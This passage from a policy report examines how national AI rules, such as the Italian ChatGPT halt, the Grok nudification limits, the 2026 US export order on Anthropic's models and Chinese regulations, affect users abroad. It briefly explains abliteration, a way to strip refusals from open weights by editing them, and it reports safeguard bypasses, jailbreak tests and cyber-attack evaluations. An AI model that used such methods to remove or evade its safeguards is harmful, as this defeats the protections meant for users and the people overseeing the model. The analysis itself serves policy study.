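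The chat-history setting is the most likely example of spillover. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced it for all users on 25 April, three days before the service returned to Italy. The announcement did not mention the Garante, and it described the setting as easier than OpenAI's existing opt-out process. The timing suggests the order hastened the change, but OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

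None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model. OpenAI warned that it might be technically unable to correct false statements about a person and told people to request deletion instead. The Garante had allowed deletion where correction was impossible. The changes gave people more control over their data without making the model more accurate or safer.

In November 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including its failure to run a required information campaign in the Italian media. Rome's civil court annulled the decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary a few days before the halt, and Ireland's regulator had recognised it as the company's EU base in February 2024. The court held that the Garante then lost authority over the case and should have handed it to Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum's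 *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

The threat of losing Italian customers led to changes within a month, whereas the fine came 19 months after the halt and a court overturned it.

### Meta's licence for multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its future multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, which draws on a report by Axios, explains that Meta wanted to avoid charges, bans or fines under the EU's privacy laws. European data regulators had said that Meta might be breaking those laws by training on data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had also withdrawn generative models from Brazil after the country's data protection authority struck down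 part of its privacy policy.

Meta then wrote the exclusion into its licences. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that the Llama 3.2 terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models. The model's pages on Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* kept the exclusion in 2025. Text-only Llama models remained available to Europeans.

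The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product built on these models. A company in Lyon has no right to adapt the multimodal Llama 4 weights, but its staff may use an app that a company in Nairobi has built with them. In its licence FAQ, Meta says that someone who lives in the EU and works for a company outside it may use the models for work but not for private purposes.

Europeans can therefore still be exposed to a model's faults, while independent researchers living in the EU have no licence to examine its weights. The exclusion did not change how Meta trained or tested the models it released elsewhere. It also depends mostly on people obeying the licence, since anyone outside the EU who has downloaded the weights can pass on a copy.

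The licence might also affect who counts as the model's provider under the AI Act when another company builds the model into a product, because that depends on whether the original developer has clearly excluded the EU. Meta's terms exclude developers based in the EU but let European customers use finished products that contain the model. It is uncertain whether this partial exclusion would count as a clear one.

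### Delayed launches and the laws companies blamed

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. That September Apple also held back live translation through its AirPods earphones, citing the same law. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, reached the EU in March 2025, after a dispute with Ireland's data regulator over training on Europeans' posts.

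These decisions are weak evidence of how developers will respond to the AI Act's duties for foundation models, because none of the companies blamed the Act and most of the decisions came before those duties began in August 2025. Apple's and Meta's explanations should also be treated with some caution, because both companies wanted the EU to relax the laws they blamed. Neither law required the companies to use the extra time to test for dangerous capabilities.

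### The limits on Grok's images

Shortly before Christmas 2025, the social media platform X added a button that let users edit any image on the platform with Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI (Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, citing AFP). Some users had Grok remove clothes from images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted at least 23,000 sexualised images of children (cited in Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

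X first restricted image editing to paying users, but TechSpot (2026) reported that this blocked free users only when they replied publicly to Grok's account. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app. On 14 January 2026, X announced two further limits, which DW quotes.

| What X restricted | Where the limit applied |
|---|---|
| Editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis | Everywhere, for free and paying users |
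| Generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes | Only where such images are illegal |

Editing starts from an existing photograph, while generating creates a new picture from a written request. In a country without a relevant law, a user might therefore still have been able to ask Grok for a new picture of a named person in underwear. Some reports did not clearly separate the two. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), for example, applied the geographical limit to editing too. X's statement also covered only Grok's account and Grok inside X, not the separate Grok app.

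Indonesia and Malaysia had already become the first countries to block Grok, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). India, France, Canada and the EU had called for action against X. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and X later applied its geographical limit in the UK. California's attorney general also began an investigation.

X therefore acted under pressure from the public and from several governments, including that of the state where xAI is based. The worldwide editing limit may be a case of regulatory spillover, but nobody can attribute it to one country's rules. The limit came almost two weeks before the European Commission opened its case.

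X's response also shows that a company can apply a practice worldwide even when it is able to vary it by country. X limited the generation of new images only in countries with relevant laws, so it could have limited editing the same way, probably at little cost. Reputation is therefore a better explanation for the worldwide limit on editing than the cost of keeping two versions.

### How platform law reached Grok

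The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for foundation models in January 2026, so it used the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services in the EU, including the spread of illegal content.

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X met these duties when it deployed Grok. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding functions that critically changed the platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

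The DSA gave the Commission power over X as a platform, regardless of which AI model it used. A small company offering the same image generator in its own app would not have the duties of a very large platform. This limit could matter even for Grok, which comes in three variants. Vergnolle argues that each variant is either part of X's service or related closely enough that X should have covered it in its risk assessments.

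X published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The DSA has the same weakness as safety frameworks, because a company that assesses itself can leave out its most dangerous product.

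The investigation was still undecided in early December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025, but for other matters, such as misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department had backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled. The Commission may expect similar opposition if it penalises X over Grok.

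### From the Grok affair to the EU ban

The Grok affair also led the EU to change its AI law. Parliament and the member states were already revising the AI Act to delay some of its requirements, and they used the revision to ban "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images. The EU had previously dealt with such images mainly through rules on content, privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led Parliament's work on the revision, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

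In March 2026, Parliament wanted to exempt AI systems with effective safety measures from the rule against AI that undresses people, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the May agreement with member states, which covered both systems made to undress people and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore break the rule even if its developer never intended it to undress anyone.

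The EU published the revision on 24 July 2026, and the new prohibitions have applied since 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises them:

- Nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that creates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent.
- Nobody may use AI to create child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence.

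The ban also applies to foreign developers that offer their systems in the EU. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum fine for breaking the rules on foundation models. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled the practical arrangements (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

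On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they prevented nudification apps from spreading through their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). It also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. Her criticism is persuasive for X, which already had duties under the DSA. But the ban adds to the existing rules for smaller developers and specialised apps, because it applies to platforms of any size. The ban may not cover pictures of people in bikinis, which X now restricts, because they might not show "intimate parts".

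People outside the EU may gain little from the ban. The requirement for reasonable safety measures does not specify whether a developer must train the model to refuse these requests or can filter them only for European users. Apple or Google could also remove an app from their European stores alone.

### Do regional versions disprove spillover?

A sceptic could argue that these cases refute the idea that strict rules spread. OpenAI added an age check only for Italians, Meta withheld models from Europeans, and X applied one of its limits only where the images were illegal. If companies can treat countries differently this easily, a government has little reason to expect its rules to protect anyone abroad.

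Defenders of the spillover theory can reply that the Italian age check and X's geographical filter were divisible practices, meaning ones a developer can limit to one country, and that the theory does not predict such practices will spread by themselves. Neither OpenAI nor X responded by training a second model with weaker safeguards for the rest of the world. Doing so would be much stronger evidence against the theory than adding a local notice.

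This reply works for ChatGPT and Grok but not for Llama. Training data shapes a model's weights, so it is as hard to vary by country as a capability test. Meta mostly left the European market rather than change its training for everyone. The developer in the earlier hypothetical did the same because staying would have cost more than it earned. Meta's decision is compatible with the theory, but it gave people abroad no extra protection.

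Meta had unusually little revenue to lose by withholding Llama models from the EU, because it gave the weights away. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much more by withholding a flagship model, because they charge European customers for access. The Llama case is therefore a better guide to what other developers of free, open-weight models might do than to how companies that sell access will respond to the AI Act.

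## What happens when a developer's own government restricts a model?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from every country, including the United States, because the US government had restricted who could use them. By contrast, Meta itself decided to keep its multimodal Llama models out of Europe.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

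### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That night Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

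Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. His order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

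In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It suspected that no developer could yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a law that made the process fair and transparent.

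This objection is strong if the Commerce Department would act on any bypass of a model's safeguards, since every developer's safeguards have weaknesses. It is weaker if the department was concerned only about models with exceptional hacking ability, because few models would then be at risk of restriction. Outsiders cannot tell which standard Lutnick applied, because he published none. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. However, Anthropic's comparison with other models rests mainly on its own tests.

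Some commentators suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that June at the government's request. This suggests a wider concern about hacking, even if only Anthropic received an order.

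### Is using a model an export?

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Most controls apply to items on a public list. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of advanced models to that list, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used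 them for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's order. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it control items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

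The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The reasoning is that people can take technical knowledge home with them. If a Californian engineer shows controlled source code to a Kenyan colleague on a work visa, for example, the regulations count this as an export to Kenya. The rule would not apply if the colleague were a US citizen or permanent resident.

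The government's case was weakest on whether using a model counts as a "release". A Fable 5 customer receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not necessarily a release. It had also said, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

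Commerce could argue that foreign rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might have wanted to control.

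| Target of the control | Is providing it an export? | Who would need a licence to receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, this is the clearest case | Foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who could get such answers despite the filters |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful under existing rules | All foreign users |

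Anthropic understood the order to cover any use, which has the weakest legal basis of the three. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Four House members from both parties had also questioned the order, asking in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

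### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The location of a request does not show whether a user in San Francisco holds a Kenyan passport.

Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either, because many people use a model through software that their employer has connected to the developer's API, and the developer may know only the employer. National Law Review warned businesses that foreign employees could come under the controls even if an internal tool sent requests to the model on their behalf. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

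Developers can normally restrict access to a hosted model by country, but this order restricted it by nationality. With more time, Anthropic could have collected identity documents or sold access only to organisations that checked their staff's nationality. If developers set up such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep using the same model.

### How the controls ended

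In a new letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also permitted access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Approving whole organisations avoided the need to check each user's nationality.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick confirmed the decision in a post on X, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models could reach the wrong users (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

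Reuters and Spencer Fane both describe three commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic's announcement contains similar promises but presents them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, not as conditions for lifting the controls. The claim that they were conditions is therefore based on accounts of the letter.

| Commitment reported from the letter | Closest promise in Anthropic's announcement |
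|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate serious ways around its safeguards quickly, and let the government test the fixes |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to some new models, and help to develop a voluntary industry standard |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Tell officials about significant misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |

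Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The early access resembles the government's voluntary testing agreements, but Anthropic would find it harder to refuse after losing its two newest models for 18 days.

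Anthropic also added a filter for the reported weakness before it relaunched Fable 5. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users in Kenya get the inconvenience as well as the protection. This looks like regulatory spillover from the developer's home country, but Anthropic might have fixed the weakness without the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If he is right, Anthropic probably added the filter because of the order.

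### The power of a home government

The US government stopped both models everywhere within hours, despite doubts about its legal authority. Anthropic's managers work in the United States and risked prosecution if they kept the models running while a court considered the matter. If the European Commission had objected to Fable 5, it could at most have used its market-restriction power to keep the model out of the EU, and customers in San Francisco and Nairobi could have continued to use it. Lutnick's order would not have stopped a model everywhere if its weights had already been released openly, because nobody can recall released weights.

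A home government may also use its power mainly to protect its own citizens. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including health care, power and water providers, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). They used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The shutdown protected foreign hospitals from anyone who would have misused Fable 5, but it also took a defensive tool away from some of those hospitals. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access for its international partners.

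### Reactions in Europe and Canada

The European Commission said that measures against the risks of advanced AI "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Virkkunen, called for rapid adoption of proposals to reduce the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology. One would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

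Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Canada had received access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). At a G7 summit days after the order, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The French president said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

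Many Europeans described the order as a "kill switch", meaning that the American government could turn off technology they depend on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that Europe needs its own frontier models because running American services in French data centres would not remove this risk. The developer would still have to obey American law.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a misguided response. American customers lost access too, which partly supports his view. But the sovereignty argument does not depend on hostile intent, because a French laboratory that relies on Fable 5 has the same problem whether Washington wants to hurt Europe or fails to consider it.

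Sovereignty is a better argument about access than about safety. A French developer would be outside Washington's direct control, but that would not make its models safer. The French developer Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety grades.

### The comparison with encryption

The United States also used export controls in the 1990s to limit foreign access to strong encryption, which protects data by scrambling it. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, often 40 bits long, which were much easier to break. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a weaker version to most foreigners. The government relaxed most of these controls in 2000, after years of complaints that foreign companies could sell stronger products.

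US export controls on encryption made people abroad less safe, and later Americans too. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on weak export-grade encryption, which developers had never fully removed.

This history suggests that a home country's security rules may not protect everyone. The comparison is limited, though, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas Mythos 5 can help both attackers and defenders. The encryption rules also set a known limit that companies could design products to meet, while Anthropic received a ban without criteria.

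The 2026 order worked immediately because Anthropic kept its models on servers it could control. The encryption controls could not do so once strong software was circulating abroad, because people could copy it and pass it on. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* also distinguishes advanced models from software that people can download and transfer.

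Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that had prompted the order. If foreign models can do the same work, a government that switches off its own companies' models cannot keep the capability from people abroad.

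## Do China's rules cover the models it exports?

China's binding rules for generative AI cover services offered to people in mainland China. They impose few requirements on developers that publish model weights for use abroad, so people in other countries who download a Chinese model may get fewer safeguards than users of the same model in China.

Many people use Chinese open-weight models. A Stanford analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the platform were adapted from Chinese models.

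### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main rules are China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 limits them to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". It also exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Beijing developer that served only foreign customers would therefore fall outside the Measures, even though China has the power to regulate it.

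Providers inside China must prevent prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and take steps against discrimination. They must also use lawful training data, handle complaints, and explain their data and algorithms to inspectors. If a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

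Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file information about their algorithms. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft would have required an assessment before a company offered any generative AI service to the public. The final wording is narrower but still covers most public chatbots in practice.

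A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 risks, mostly concerning illegal content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. In one of the tests, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. A model could pass the assessment without anyone measuring how much it helps a skilled attacker break into a computer network.

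China also applies the Measures to foreign services offered to users in China. Under Article 20, the cyberspace regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against those that break the rules. No article gives similar protection to people abroad who use a Chinese model.

### Newer rules on labels, agents and exports

Since 1 September 2025, online services in China have had to label AI-generated content with a mark that people can see or hear and with hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. This duty also falls on the service, so a company abroad that runs the weights on its own computers can leave out both labels.

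In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy that addresses a more severe danger, "operational loss of control" over AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. This duty is hard to enforce until someone defines how good those abilities must be. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities were also building a safety benchmark for AI models.

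A proposal of 16 October 2026 comes closest to governing exported models. The commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
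- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), describes a narrower version of the proposal, in which the developer must also have trained the model on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

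The Commerce Ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the thresholds are mostly based on a model's size and rank, so a small model trained for hacking might need no licence, while a large, harmless one would. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry also promises automatic licences in cases involving open-source development, which would let these exports go ahead once the company registers them. Access through apps and websites would be exempt. The proposal would give Beijing a record of exports and the power to refuse some of them, but it would not require a safety test.

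A temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the public consultation ran until 15 November. Later that month, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open-source model. The draft has evidently not ended open releases of very large models.

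### One model from Beijing to Brazil

Suppose a developer in Beijing launches a chatbot in China and publishes the model's weights on Hugging Face. A firm in São Paulo downloads the weights and builds a writing assistant for Brazilians.

| Step | Main rule that applies | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model in Beijing | The Interim Measures' rules on training data, because the developer will serve the mainland public | Training to refuse dangerous requests becomes part of the weights |
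| The chatbot opens in China | The Interim Measures and the labelling rules | The developer adds filters, monitoring and labels on its own servers |
| The developer publishes the weights | Export registration, if the draft covers the model | The filters, monitoring and labels stay behind, and the developer can't recall copies |
| The São Paulo firm adapts the model | Brazilian law, such as its data-protection law | The firm can remove the refusals |
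| A Brazilian sends a request | Brazilian law | Only the safeguards that the firm kept or added remain |

Removing a model's refusals takes little work. In one method, abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern that produces refusals, then edits the weights to suppress it. This requires far less computation than training a model.

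If the Brazilian used the developer's own app instead, the Interim Measures would still not apply, because the user is not in mainland China. The developer would at least keep control of its filters and could ban the account. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government has more direct power over the download page than the Chinese government does.

Chinese law may still affect users in São Paulo. If a provider follows Article 14 by training its model to avoid forbidden topics, the published weights keep that training. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, listed censorship among the risks it found in DeepSeek's models in 2025. A Brazilian user might therefore get a model that follows Beijing's limits on political speech but has none of the filters that protect Chinese users.

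### Open weights under EU law

A developer that offers an open-weight model with systemic risk for download in the EU is subject to all the AI Act's duties. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fifth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. EU law may therefore require a Chinese developer to evaluate a model that those states' frontier laws do not cover.

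Revenue thresholds create the same gap. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), well below the states' $500 million threshold. Its maximum EU fine would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of that revenue.

If the developer has no European office, the AI Office can send its questions to the authorised representative that the Act requires. A developer that never appointed one has already broken the law. If the model's weights are open, the AI Office can also download the model and test it without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

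Acting on a bad result would be harder, because the EU may be unable to collect a fine or recall the weights. The AI Office has more influence over a developer that also sells access to its model in Europe, since the developer must stay in the market to keep that business.

The Act also does little about someone who removes a model's safeguards later. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person who does it would usually avoid the Act's duties for model providers, although other laws might apply to how they use the modified model.

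### What Chinese developers promise and publish

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul commitments, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models adversarially, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. The commitments are voluntary and do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

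The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025 does propose such limits. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and sets two thresholds for each. Developers should strengthen safeguards when a model crosses the "yellow line", which is an early warning, and suspend development or deployment when it crosses the "red line". In the laboratory's first tests under the framework, no model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

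The framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, and they vary in what they publish about safety. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included adversarial tests and compared the results with those of other open-weight models. Alibaba has published a separate family of filter models, Qwen3Guard, but it can't make the São Paulo firm install one.

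DeepSeek published a safety assessment of its R1 model alongside a 2025 article in *Nature*. The company rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding its external risk-control system raised the rating to superior. People who download the weights do not get that system and would have to build their own for similar protection.

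Chinese organisations also test these models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu models by CAICT, a government-linked research academy. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. It has found serious problems in other tests but has anonymised most of those results, so a foreign buyer can't tell which models to avoid.

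### Government tests of Chinese models

American and British government evaluators have published the most detailed recent results. They estimate a Chinese model's lag by finding an earlier American model with similar scores and comparing the two release dates.

| Evaluator and model | What the test measured | Similar American model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
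| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ together. The probability that the model solves the task is

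p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's tests of safeguards on GLM-5.2 gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked against it. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to act as an agent and turn a software flaw into a working attack, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. For these tests, CAISI left the developers' filters on for the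 American models but ran GLM-5.2 without any filter that Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison is therefore fair for people who download the weights but may understate the protection on Z.ai's service.

Weak refusals can also help defenders. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

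In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

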